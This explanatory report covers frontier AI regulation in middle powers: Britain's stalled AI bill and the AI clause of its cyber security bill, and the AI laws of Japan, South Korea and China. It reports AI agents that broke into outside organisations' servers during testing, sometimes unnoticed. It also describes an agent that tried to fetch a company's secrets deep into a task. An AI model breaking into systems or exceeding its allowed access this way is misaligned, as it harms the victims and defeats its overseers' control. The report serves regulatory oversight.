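# Frontier AI regulation outside the EU and the US: voluntary and statutory approaches, and the search for international influence

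## What can a country regulate if the leading AI companies are elsewhere?

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A model is the trained program, and a system is the product around it, such as a chatbot or an agent, which works through a task in many steps and can use tools such as a web browser. Most companies at the frontier are American or Chinese. This is awkward for middle powers, which have international influence but are neither the United States nor China, because the models their hospitals and banks use come mostly from companies that answer to another government. *Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), lists the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea among the middle powers.

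Because the definition is relative, the frontier keeps moving, and no fixed technical line separates frontier models from others. Legislators who need a line often use a compute threshold, so that rules apply once training a model takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP). For its statistics, the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey, uses a hand-picked list of "notable" models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Models are included for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for heavy citation, so the list is wider than the frontier.

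### Who has the models and the computing power

On that list, the United States produced 50 notable models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites later figures from South Korea's science ministry, which reports 59 American, 35 Chinese and 8 Korean models for the same year. Totals rise over time because Epoch keeps adding older models to its database. Neither count shows that South Korea has several frontier developers, and Brookings judges that the Korean models trail the best American and Chinese ones.

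Computing power ("compute") is distributed at least as unevenly. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records, puts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for the rest of the world.

Those figures show where the chips are, but not who owns them, and American companies often build data centres abroad. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone has about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate may come to about a third of China's total. Ownership matters to regulators because a government can license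 a data centre and its power supply while a company based abroad decides what runs inside it.

Britain, Germany and Japan used to be supercomputing powers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older dataset, already showed them with only a marginal role in AI, partly because private companies took over the field. Industry's share of AI compute in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public money is unlikely to reverse this soon. Brookings expects five American companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, while the EU's programme of AI "gigafactories" offers up to €10 billion of public funding and is meant to attract at least €20 billion from investors.

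In June 2026, a US government decision cut other countries off from Anthropic's most advanced AI model, Mythos. Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude models, had just extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, according to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), the US government directed the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit the release of its next model. The US government lifted both restrictions within weeks, through what *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes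 as informal negotiations.

### Four points at which a state can act

A state can act on a frontier model when a company trains or releases it, when people in the country use it, and when the government buys it. A country that hosts no leading developer can act more easily at some of these points than at others.

A country without leading AI companies mostly cannot regulate how frontier models are trained. Its parliament can pass rules on training, which might cover safety tests during development or the security of the finished model, but they would bind only developers on its territory. Japan's Noetra venture, which has 44 investors and is building models for robotics, falls under Japanese law. However, it is not a developer of general-purpose frontier models, and Brookings points out that its planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips remains subject to US jurisdiction. Some countries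 have indirect influence over training elsewhere through the supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Europe, Japan and South Korea supply machines, materials and memory that the American industry needs. Winter-Levy and colleagues think such chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, while Brookings warns against using them to apply pressure. On either view, they give a country bargaining power but no authority to regulate training abroad.

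A middle power can partly regulate the release of AI models. It can make testing or disclosure a condition of offering a model in its own market, though it cannot stop an American company from launching that model in America. The effect of such a condition depends on how much the company wants the country's customers. According to Brookings, access to the European market has changed the behaviour of large US technology companies. Singapore has far fewer customers, and a developer that dislikes its terms could choose not to launch there. Open-weight models are even harder to regulate this way because anyone can download and run them, which leaves no single supplier to block. Near-frontier Chinese models of this kind also cost very little to obtain.

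A government can apply most of its ordinary powers to the use of AI within its borders. The hospital or electricity company that deploys a model is in the country and already has a regulator. The state can require a human to approve certain decisions, or ban a model from certain settings, without the developer's cooperation. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI, so a hospital with a legal duty to assess a model would depend heavily on what the supplier chose to tell it.

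A country can also regulate through government purchasing, usually without a new law. A ministry can put its requirements in the contract, and a company that wants the business accepts them. But the ministry may need the product more than the company needs the contract. ECFR treats guaranteed access to frontier models as necessary for protection against cyberattacks, among other things, and a buyer with that need cannot easily turn down a deal.

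Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind, a leading developer, is based in London, and its offices and researchers there come under British law. But its owner, Google, is American, and Stanford HAI lists DeepMind's research under Google when it counts models by organisation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assumes that such laboratories run mostly on their parent company's chips. Parliament could put duties on the London company, but it is much less clear that these would reach a training run on Google's machines abroad or a release decision at Google's headquarters. Google could also move some of the work abroad.

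### The agent incidents of 2026

The debate changed in July 2026 because AI agents under test had entered real computer systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, during an evaluation. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that its models had hacked three other organisations, with the earliest cases dating from April. Two of the three told Anthropic that they had not detected the activity (Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Associated Press, 2026). Meta made a similar disclosure, but The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives no details. In late August OpenAI released a technical report on the Hugging Face case. The company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according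 to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

For countries without a leading developer, the stage at which this happened matters more than the number of victims. The agents were in testing, and one of Anthropic's models was an internal research model. Rules about use in hospitals or clauses in government contracts would not have applied to those tests, yet any organisation with a server on the internet could have been the target. A country can suffer harm from a model that nobody has released there, at the stage of development where its own law is weakest. The incidents also strengthened the case for incident reporting, meaning notice to a public authority that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. The duty to report would have to fall on the developer, because victims cannot report what they have not noticed. On 21 September, the leaders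 of twenty countries and the EU issued a declaration that cited such cases and called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared methods for reporting serious incidents. The Straits Times notes that neither the United States nor China took part.

### From guidelines to a ban on release

Governments' options range from advice to prohibition. Some of the clearest examples of the stronger measures are American. *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a law firm's summary by Tam, covers the state laws among them.

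| Instrument | If a developer ignores it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Nothing happens formally | India's AI governance guidelines, part of a model that ECFR calls light-touch |
| Voluntary agreement | The company loses face, and perhaps goodwill in government | The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safeguard in Tam's summary |
| Procurement condition | The company loses the contract | A health service that buys only models an outside laboratory has tested (an invented case) |
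| Framework law | Usually very little, since the law mainly sets principles, plans and institutions | Japan's AI law, which ECFR describes as focused on innovation |
| Enforceable duty | The state can seek a penalty | California's law, under which large developers must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents |
| Power to forbid release | The company cannot lawfully offer the model | The US order of June 2026 that barred foreign access to Anthropic's models |

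A procurement condition often constrains a company more than a framework law does, even though parliament has passed only the law. People who argue about AI regulation regularly confuse whether a rule is statutory with whether it is strict.

A statutory approach regulates through an act of parliament or rules made under one, with or without penalties. A non-statutory approach steers developers through guidelines, agreements, public testing, funding and procurement, without placing any AI-specific legal duty on them. Both terms describe where an instrument comes from, not how strictly it limits what a company may do. Japan's law and the EU AI Act are both statutory, but Japan's is mild and the EU's is fairly strict for some developers. The reported pressure on OpenAI in June did not rest on any AI statute, but the company still limited its release.

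The order to Anthropic is harder to classify. The Commerce Department had legal authority for it, but under export-control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart count this among the improvised fixes that accumulate when a legislature does not pass laws suited to a new technology. They cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call it "presidential regulation" and find it less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. If they are right, the best argument for legislation may be that it gives companies published rules they can plan around, which stay in force when the executive changes its mind. A government with jurisdiction over a company can already take severe measures without an AI law. But parliaments are slow, and a definition of frontier AI written into law this year could be out of date by the time the law takes effect.

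A law can also be stricter on paper than in practice. If a company has no staff, assets or valuable customers in a country, a fine there does little to deter it, and a legally binding duty works much like a guideline.

### How to tell whether a country has influence

Many middle powers that lack jurisdiction over the leading AI companies hope to have influence instead. A claim of influence is hard to refute unless it refers to an observable change. The most direct change is in what developers do, as when a company delays a release, repairs a fault or lets outside testers in, and would not otherwise have done so. A country also has influence if another state adopts or amends a rule because of its example or pressure. A government also benefits when it learns facts about frontier models that it could not have got from public sources. Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body evaluates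 a model before release, can provide such facts. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this kind of testing.

The September declaration would pass these tests if a developer gave independent evaluators access because of it, or if a government outside the original group wrote the declaration's reporting proposals into law. By the same tests, a well-attended summit or a long list of signatures is not yet influence. Knowledge can go unused, and it is the hardest of the three to verify from outside because governments and companies often keep test results confidential.

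Throughout, it is hard to show that a government caused a developer to change what it did. Anthropic made a large change when it searched through its old test runs and disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had missed. A government that had been calling for such reviews could not assume that it had caused this one, because Anthropic said it began the search in response to the incident at its competitor OpenAI.

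## Why has Britain gone without a frontier AI law?

No act of the British Parliament places duties on a company because it develops frontier AI. Ministers have talked of passing such a law since early 2024, first under the Conservatives and then under Labour, which had promised one in its election manifesto. General laws, including those on data protection, equality and consumer rights, still apply to AI companies, and the Online Safety Act covers some chatbots. By early December 2026, the nearest thing to a frontier AI law was a clause on AI agents in a cyber security bill that was not yet in force.

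### The 2023 white paper

The British approach dates from March 2023, when Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. White papers set out policy and have no legal force. This one asked existing regulators to apply five principles in their own fields:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and somebody should keep assessing their risks.
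- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should know when an organisation is using AI and be able to learn enough about how it reaches its results.
- Fairness: AI should not undermine legal rights or discriminate unfairly.
- Accountability and governance: identifiable people should answer for a system.
- Contestability and redress: people should have a way to challenge a harmful decision.

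The government created no AI regulator and gave existing regulators no new powers, so each could interpret the same principle differently. The Financial Conduct Authority would consider fairness in credit decisions, while the medicines regulator would ask whether a diagnostic tool works equally well for all patients. Ministers argued that rigid legal requirements could hold back innovation, and that regulators who knew a field would best judge its risks. They kept open the option of a statutory duty on regulators to have due regard to the principles, but that duty would not have applied to developers.

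This approach relies almost entirely on the state's control over how people use AI within the country. That works well for a diagnostic tool but badly for a general-purpose model, which may be used in a bank, a school and a power company. None of their regulators is responsible for how the developer trained the model or for what its agents do during testing, which is when the break-ins of 2026 happened.

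The Conservative government conceded part of this in February 2024, in its response to the consultation on the white paper. It expected that every country would eventually need AI legislation, once governments understood the risks better, and it set out a case for binding requirements on the few developers of the most capable general-purpose models. It declined to introduce them straight away because early rules could soon become outdated. It gave regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April.

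### The promised bill

Labour went into the July 2024 election promising binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Two weeks after winning, it put a weaker version in the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament. The government would "seek to establish" appropriate legislation, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI. According to Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, the speech did announce a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Two years later that bill became the vehicle for the AI clause.

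In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give AISI more independence from ministers. In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing unnamed Labour sources, that a bill once expected before Christmas would not appear before the summer. In June it reported that Kyle now wanted a comprehensive bill that would also cover copyright and would not be ready before the next King's Speech. Liz Kendall replaced him in September. Her main announcement on AI rules that autumn was a plan for sandboxes, in which companies may test products under supervision while a regulator relaxes some of the usual requirements. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, contained no AI bill.

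Responsibility for AI policy has also moved between departments. The department that wrote the white paper no longer exists, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The culture department has taken over the cyber bill, and the minister for AI now issues his statements from the Cabinet Office. This reorganisation can't have helped, though it would be hard to prove that it delayed legislation.

### Official and reported reasons for the delay

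Ministers have given some reasons for waiting in public. Others come only from journalists and their unnamed sources.

| Reason | Where it comes from | What it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing regulators can deal with AI where people use it | Official, from the 2023 white paper onwards | The lack of a general AI law, though not the lack of duties on frontier developers |
| Early rules would soon be out of date | Official, in the response of February 2024 | The Conservatives' decision to wait |
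| Ministers wanted to stay in step with the Trump administration | Press account, the Guardian, February 2025 | The pause in early 2025 |
| A law could drive away AI companies and their investment | Press account as a reason for holding back the bill, though ministers officially stress growth | The pause in early 2025 and the silence since |
| The copyright dispute had to be settled in the same bill | Press account, the Guardian, June 2025 | The replacement of a short bill by a long one |
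| Sandboxes would help companies more | Official, in the plans of October 2025, though not offered as a reason to drop the bill | A shift in the government's priorities |

The explanation about Washington first rested on anonymous sources, but later events have made it more believable. In June 2026 the US government showed that it could cut off British users from an American model within days. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), described weeks of work with the companies and the US government to retain AISI's access to models before release. Having to negotiate for this access gives the British government a reason not to annoy those who grant it. It is still an inference that this explains the missing bill, and no minister has given it as the reason.

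Some evidence bears on the investment argument, or at least on the related fear that companies will release models later in a country that regulates them. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an article for the news site UnHerd, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Smith blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so the 7% must have other causes, perhaps data protection or online safety rules, or commercial choices that have little to do with regulation. Even if stricter European rules accounted for the whole difference between the two figures, they would affect four more releases in every hundred, which seems a fairly modest drawback. These percentages count all releases equally,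 though, and delaying the one model that is best at finding flaws in a country's software could do far more harm than delaying a dozen others.

The dispute over copyright only partly explains the delay. Musicians, authors and publishers were fighting the government over whether AI companies could train models on their work without permission, and in the spring of 2025 the House of Lords repeatedly sent a data bill back to the Commons over the issue. Ministers chose to tie safety testing to this dispute, so testing rules could move no faster than it did, but a short bill on testing could have gone ahead alone. Regulatory sandboxes are no obstacle either, because a government can relax the rules for a company trying out a legal chatbot and still require OpenAI to report serious incidents.

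Labour had the votes to pass a law, having won a majority of more than 150 seats in 2024. The record does not establish a single cause, but the pattern is familiar from other fields of regulation.

A bill would certainly have caused trouble with AI companies and with Washington, while the harms it would have protected against had mostly not happened yet.

### What the public wants

Public opposition does not explain the delay. The Alan Turing Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, surveyed 3,513 British adults in late 2024. Of those surveyed, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in an earlier round. Most respondents (88%) thought it important that the government or regulators have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm.

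In a YouGov poll of 2,344 adults in January 2025, 87% supported a law requiring AI developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% supported outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. Control AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, commissioned the poll, and Time magazine reported it.

People can easily agree with a survey question that offers safety and mentions no drawbacks. Neither survey made respondents choose between an AI law and earlier access to new models, or rank a law against shorter hospital waiting lists. The figures show that a government could pass a law without much resistance from voters, but not that voters would punish a government for failing to pass one. Both surveys also predate the break-ins of 2026.

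### The government starts to move

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, the same month OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the Financial Times's view that AI seemed a largely peripheral issue for him at that point. In August, Narayan said that regulation was possible. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

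Narayan's speech in October sounded like a change of policy, but his written statement to Parliament was more cautious. In the speech, he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and told developers not to release a system if they could not control its risks, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats*. The statement's firmest commitments concerned the government's own defences. Officials had used AI in two pilot programmes to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 participating departments, and Narayan extended the work. He also announced plans for how the state should respond when AI agents cause serious harm. On legislation, he said only that the government was "considering" how to strengthen the cyber bill, for example by having organisations identify and report near misses.

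Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Even incident reporting was only under consideration, she said, and it might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies.

The government answered that it would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out, according to the summary of the official press release in HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The government tabled an amendment one week later.

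### What the cyber security bill covers

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services, such as energy, transport, water and health, to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. It extends the regulations to data centres, companies that control large amounts of electricity demand through smart devices, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT and have deep access to their systems. In the Lords debate of 14 July, which Westminster Brief records, the government gave the example of the attack on Marks & Spencer, in which the attackers got in by tricking a managed service provider.

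The bill also lets regulators designate "critical suppliers" to essential services. This category matters most for AI because frontier developers are not listed as a category of their own. The bill would cover a developer as a supplier to another organisation, such as a hospital or a power company.

MPs and peers had been trying to put AI into the bill for months before the government did. In February 2026 the Conservative technology spokesman Ben Spencer moved an amendment on incident reports (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). It would have made organisations state whether an incident involved a new kind of failure in a machine-learning system, even if someone had prevented the damage. That is close to the near-miss reporting that Narayan was considering eight months later.

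Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed an amendment that would have allowed the Secretary of State to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened lives, essential services or national security. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*, data-centre operators would install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. The government would give as much notice as possible, and an operator could challenge the decision in the High Court. After an incident, the data centre would have to take mitigation measures and start monitoring for further incidents before it reopened. Eleven MPs supported the proposal, but the government did not endorse it.

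A switch of this kind would work only on computers in Britain, so it could not stop an agent running on American servers. Control AI, the amendment's main outside backer, emphasised the case of a dangerous system running in a British data centre, which the switch could stop.

In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko proposed statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend bringing new sectors under the rules. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the government has rejected the idea of a single regulator.

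### The AI clause

The government tabled its own AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents occur and stop them from happening again. Published accounts differ considerably on how much power the clause gives.

Jack Miller gives the narrower account of the clause in *Cyber security*, an opinion article for the broadcaster LBC. He works for HelmGuard, a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He says the clause lets the government gather information after a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent has caused an incident. Under such a power, a developer would not need permission to train a model, and nobody would have to test it before release.

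The trigger is also narrower than it sounds. Taken literally, Miller's phrase would not cover an agent that breaks into a hospital on a criminal's instructions, because the agent is under the criminal's control. It would cover a hospital's own agent that deleted patient records against instructions. Narayan had spoken in October of both AI cyber risks and loss of control, so the government may intend something wider than Miller's literal wording.

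Smith reads the clause much more broadly. She says it would give ministers very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make developers test their models, with sanctions for those that refuse. In her reading, these companies could be covered as critical suppliers. If an energy company or a data centre uses a model, the model and its developer could both come within the bill, even if the energy company has only built on open weights.

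The first half of that argument is plausible, because a bill that ignored foreign suppliers to a British power network would have an obvious gap. But using a model does not by itself make its developer a critical supplier, because a regulator has to designate the company first. Under the November 2025 version of the bill, a regulator could do so only if the company supplied a regulated organisation directly and a failure could seriously disrupt the service. An American developer with a contract to run an agent inside a power company might meet both conditions. A Chinese laboratory whose free model the power company's engineers had downloaded from the internet would be hard to describe as a direct supplier. Many organisations also buy access to models through a cloud company, which would then be the direct supplier.

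Britain is probably seeking powers over some foreign AI companies, but the headline makes it sound as if the powers would cover all of them.

Suppose that an agent being tested in California escapes and breaks into a British hospital, a case similar to the July incidents. As an operator of an essential service, the hospital would have to report a serious attack. It would know which of its systems had failed, and perhaps where the traffic had come from. But the developer would hold the agent's instructions and logs, and the warnings that its staff missed, in California. British officials could demand those records only if the developer counted as a supplier to that hospital or another regulated organisation, or if the clause covered developers in some other way. Otherwise, Polo's complaint about reporting by victims would still apply.

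Near misses remain mostly outside the legal duties. Miller says that under the bill organisations would report them voluntarily, if at all. He describes an agent at his own company that tried to fetch secrets from the company's live systems before a defence stopped it. Such odd behaviour was typically hidden 50 to 100 steps into a task. Nobody would have had to report the case because it caused no incident, yet a regulator could learn something useful from it about how such agents fail. A fair objection is that agents do odd things all the time, and a duty to report every one would overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. A rule could set a threshold, such as an attempt to get past a security control, which Miller's example would have met.

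Much of the practical detail will come in secondary legislation, meaning rules that ministers make under an act. Telecompaper reports that these rules and a consultation with industry will follow. Parliament can usually accept or reject such rules but can't amend them. A broad clause suits a technology that changes every few months, but it also means MPs are approving a power before they know how ministers will use it.

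Smith complained that the government had introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial amendments, and she predicted that there would be only one real chance to examine it. MPs got another when the Commons debated the bill in late November. Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what the AI clause would cover. According to Miller, he replied that he might have to write to her. His reply doesn't prove that the clause is empty, but the government had proposed it more than a month earlier to deal with a kind of incident that had been in the news since July.

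The amendment addresses part of what Polo said in October by proposing a power where there had been only an intention. There is still no firm timetable because of the secondary legislation, and any obligation on developers depends on the scope of the clause and the supplier category. At the start of December, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* still described the bill as "upcoming".

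### Proposals for a full AI law

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants a separate AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. Its report identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, according to the summary in Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Several concern the period before release, including weak controls on training and internal use, no right for testers to access models, and no duty to have outsiders check a safety assessment. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each applies its own threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it.

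The committee would create a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, and delay or forbid a release. Ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. This proposal is far stronger than the cyber clause, but it also raises the hardest jurisdictional problem, because a British order to pause training would bind little beyond Google DeepMind's work in London. Powers over release in Britain would be easier to use, but using them would keep the model from British customers.

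Sobel has gone further with a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. It was listed for second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, on 13 November. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law unless the government gives them parliamentary time. Like the kill switch, a British ban would also apply only within Britain.

By the end of November the prime minister himself was alarmed. After a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Burnham told MPs that its speed and nature suggested the use of AI tools. Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards* reports him saying that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. AISI had just written to warn him that AI could advance faster than people's ability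 to control it. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

Burnham called for safeguards including openness from developers about risks, quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on how companies manage those risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He wants other countries to agree to them during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. In the meantime, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation. British law does not yet require frontier developers, as developers, to do any of these things, and Burnham did not announce a bill that would.

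## What do the AI laws of South Korea, Japan and China require?

While Britain put off its bill, Japan and South Korea each passed an AI act, and China added to its series of binding measures on AI services. All three countries take a statutory approach, but the consequences for a company that ignores the rules are very different in each.

| | Japan | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI, including foreign ones | Companies that develop or provide AI, including foreign ones whose conduct affects Korean users or the Korean market | Companies that offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
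| What triggers a duty | Using AI in business | A sensitive use such as healthcare, generative output, or very large training compute | Offering a service to the public, with further duties if it could influence public opinion |
| What the company must do | Cooperate with government measures | Inform users, manage risks or report on safety, depending on the trigger | Assess security, file with the regulator and label AI content |
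| Who checks | The Cabinet Office | The Ministry of Science and ICT | The Cyberspace Administration of China and its local offices |
| What happens on breach | Guidance or advice, and on some readings public naming | A corrective order, and a fine of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) | A warning, an order to correct the fault, or suspension of the service |

### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect that September. It is a framework law, and most of its articles assign tasks to the government, such as supporting research, sharing computing facilities and writing a national AI plan. The act also creates an AI Strategic Headquarters, made up of the whole cabinet under the prime minister. The law firm White & Case notes in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* that Article 10 also directs the government to take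 any legislative measures it needs, so stricter laws can follow.

Three articles matter most to companies, and commentators don't always describe them accurately.

Under Article 7, businesses "must cooperate" with national and local measures, according to the government's English translation, *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025). *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, relies on a machine translation and describes a non-binding duty to "endeavor to cooperate". The government's translation uses that softer wording in Article 6, for universities and research institutes. White & Case overstate the duty when they write that businesses must comply with government policies. The act does not explain what cooperation involves and sets no penalty for refusing, so this legal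 duty is very hard to enforce.

Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines that follow international norms. The guidelines, published on 19 December 2025, recommend that companies match their precautions to the risk, consult the people affected, manage a system throughout its life and respond quickly to new risks. Akira Komatsu's *AI Regulation in Japan* (Chambers) confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding.

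Article 16 of Japan's AI Promotion Act is the provision closest to an enforcement power. It requires the government to study AI trends and analyse cases in which AI has infringed people's rights, then give companies guidance, advice and information or take "other necessary measures". The article does not let officials demand documents or enter offices. Under Article 25, the Strategic Headquarters can ask a company for help when this is particularly necessary, but the company can refuse.

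According to Chambers, the Japanese government may also publish the names of companies that violate their obligations. FPF, more cautiously, cites Japanese press reports that such a power is likely in cases of significant infringement. Article 16 does not mention naming, so the power would have to come from the phrase "other necessary measures", which is broad enough to include a press release, though a company could dispute that. Ministers can criticise a company in public without any statute.

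The act does not define its territorial reach either. Chambers reports that discussions in parliament clarified that it should apply to foreign companies, and the December guidelines expressly include them.

### What the Basic Plans say about frontier models

The act requires the government to adopt a Basic Plan for AI. The cabinet approved the first one on 23 December 2025, and it is mainly an industrial strategy. White & Case put the draft AI budget for the 2026 fiscal year at 502.7 billion yen. More than 387 billion yen was for a model for robots and other physical machines, and 1.1 billion yen, about 0.2% of the total, was for governance.

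The plan's most concrete safety promise was to roughly double the staff of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models. In its translation of the plan, Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) undertook to do this immediately, with Britain's AISI as the benchmark. It put AISI's staff at about 200 and its budget at about £100 million. The Japanese institute had roughly 30 staff at the time, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025), so doubling would bring it to about 60, less than a third of the British number.

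The government revised the plan in July 2026, and by then frontier models had become a much larger concern. The first plan had linked Article 16 to deepfakes and similar abuse. In *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office described agents that could find software vulnerabilities and carry out attacks on their own. It promised to use Article 16 more quickly and to keep reviewing the AI Act because of "highly capable frontier AI". Japan's institute would evaluate such models for threats to national security and collect information on incidents from other countries. The plan also called for more technical staff but, unlike the first, set no target number.

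The Japanese government also wanted to use frontier models to search its critical systems for weaknesses. As in Britain, the need for access may make ministers reluctant to threaten the foreign companies that supply the models. The same plan warns against relying too heavily on any one country or company. Its stated aim was still to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world.

### Are guidance and reputation enough in Japan?

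One argument for Japan's original approach, made by FPF, is that Japanese companies value their reputation so highly that being publicly named as irresponsible may strongly deter them, even without a fine. Like British ministers, the Japanese government worried that strict rules would soon be out of date. It also feared they would discourage investment when Japan ranked only twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

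The argument from reputation is fairly persuasive for a company like NTT, which will deal with the same ministries and customers for decades, but less so for a foreign developer that earns most of its money elsewhere.

The first prominent test of Japan's AI law involved X Corp. In January 2026 people were using Grok, the AI service on Elon Musk's platform X, to make fake sexual images of real people. Japan's Cabinet Office asked X Corp for immediate improvements. On 16 January the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said that the company had not responded and that the government would consider all options, including legal measures, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026). The Malaysian news agency Bernama reported that guidance under the AI law might follow if nothing improved.

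A minister had named the company in public and had not yet received even a reply. It was early in the dispute, so the silence proves little. Even a quick change by the company would have been weak evidence that the Japanese method works, because several other governments were investigating X at the same time.

The government's own review provides better evidence. In November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group wrote that some companies had not cooperated with investigations under Article 16, according to the news site 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The group did not identify the companies or the investigations, although this was an obvious occasion to name the companies if naming is supposed to be the sanction.

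### Japan's proposal for penalties

On 27 November a government panel presented a draft reform that would add penalties to the act. Most AI would stay under the voluntary system. New duties would apply to high-performance services that could cause widespread harm, according to Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026), which draws on Japanese and other press reports. Providers would have to block answers that help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive threats, and notify the government of serious harm or a concrete risk of it. The reporting deadline is undecided, but the draft mentions California's 15 days and the 72 hours in the New York and Illinois laws as reference points.

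The government would first recommend a correction. If the company ignored it without a valid reason, the government would issue an order. Only a company that disobeyed the order or refused a demand for a report would face a penalty.

If a model helped an attacker shut down a water company, the developer would not pay a fine under this law for having left out a safeguard. It would pay one if it then refused an order to add the safeguard or refused to explain what had happened. Officials therefore don't have to define in advance how safe a model must be, and a company always knows what the government wants before it can be fined. The drawback is that the law imposes no penalty on the developer for the first disaster.

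The newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $627,000), but the official draft gives no figure. The draft also leaves open whether officials should be able to inspect company premises. The government plans to hold a public consultation and then introduce a bill in the 2027 session of parliament.

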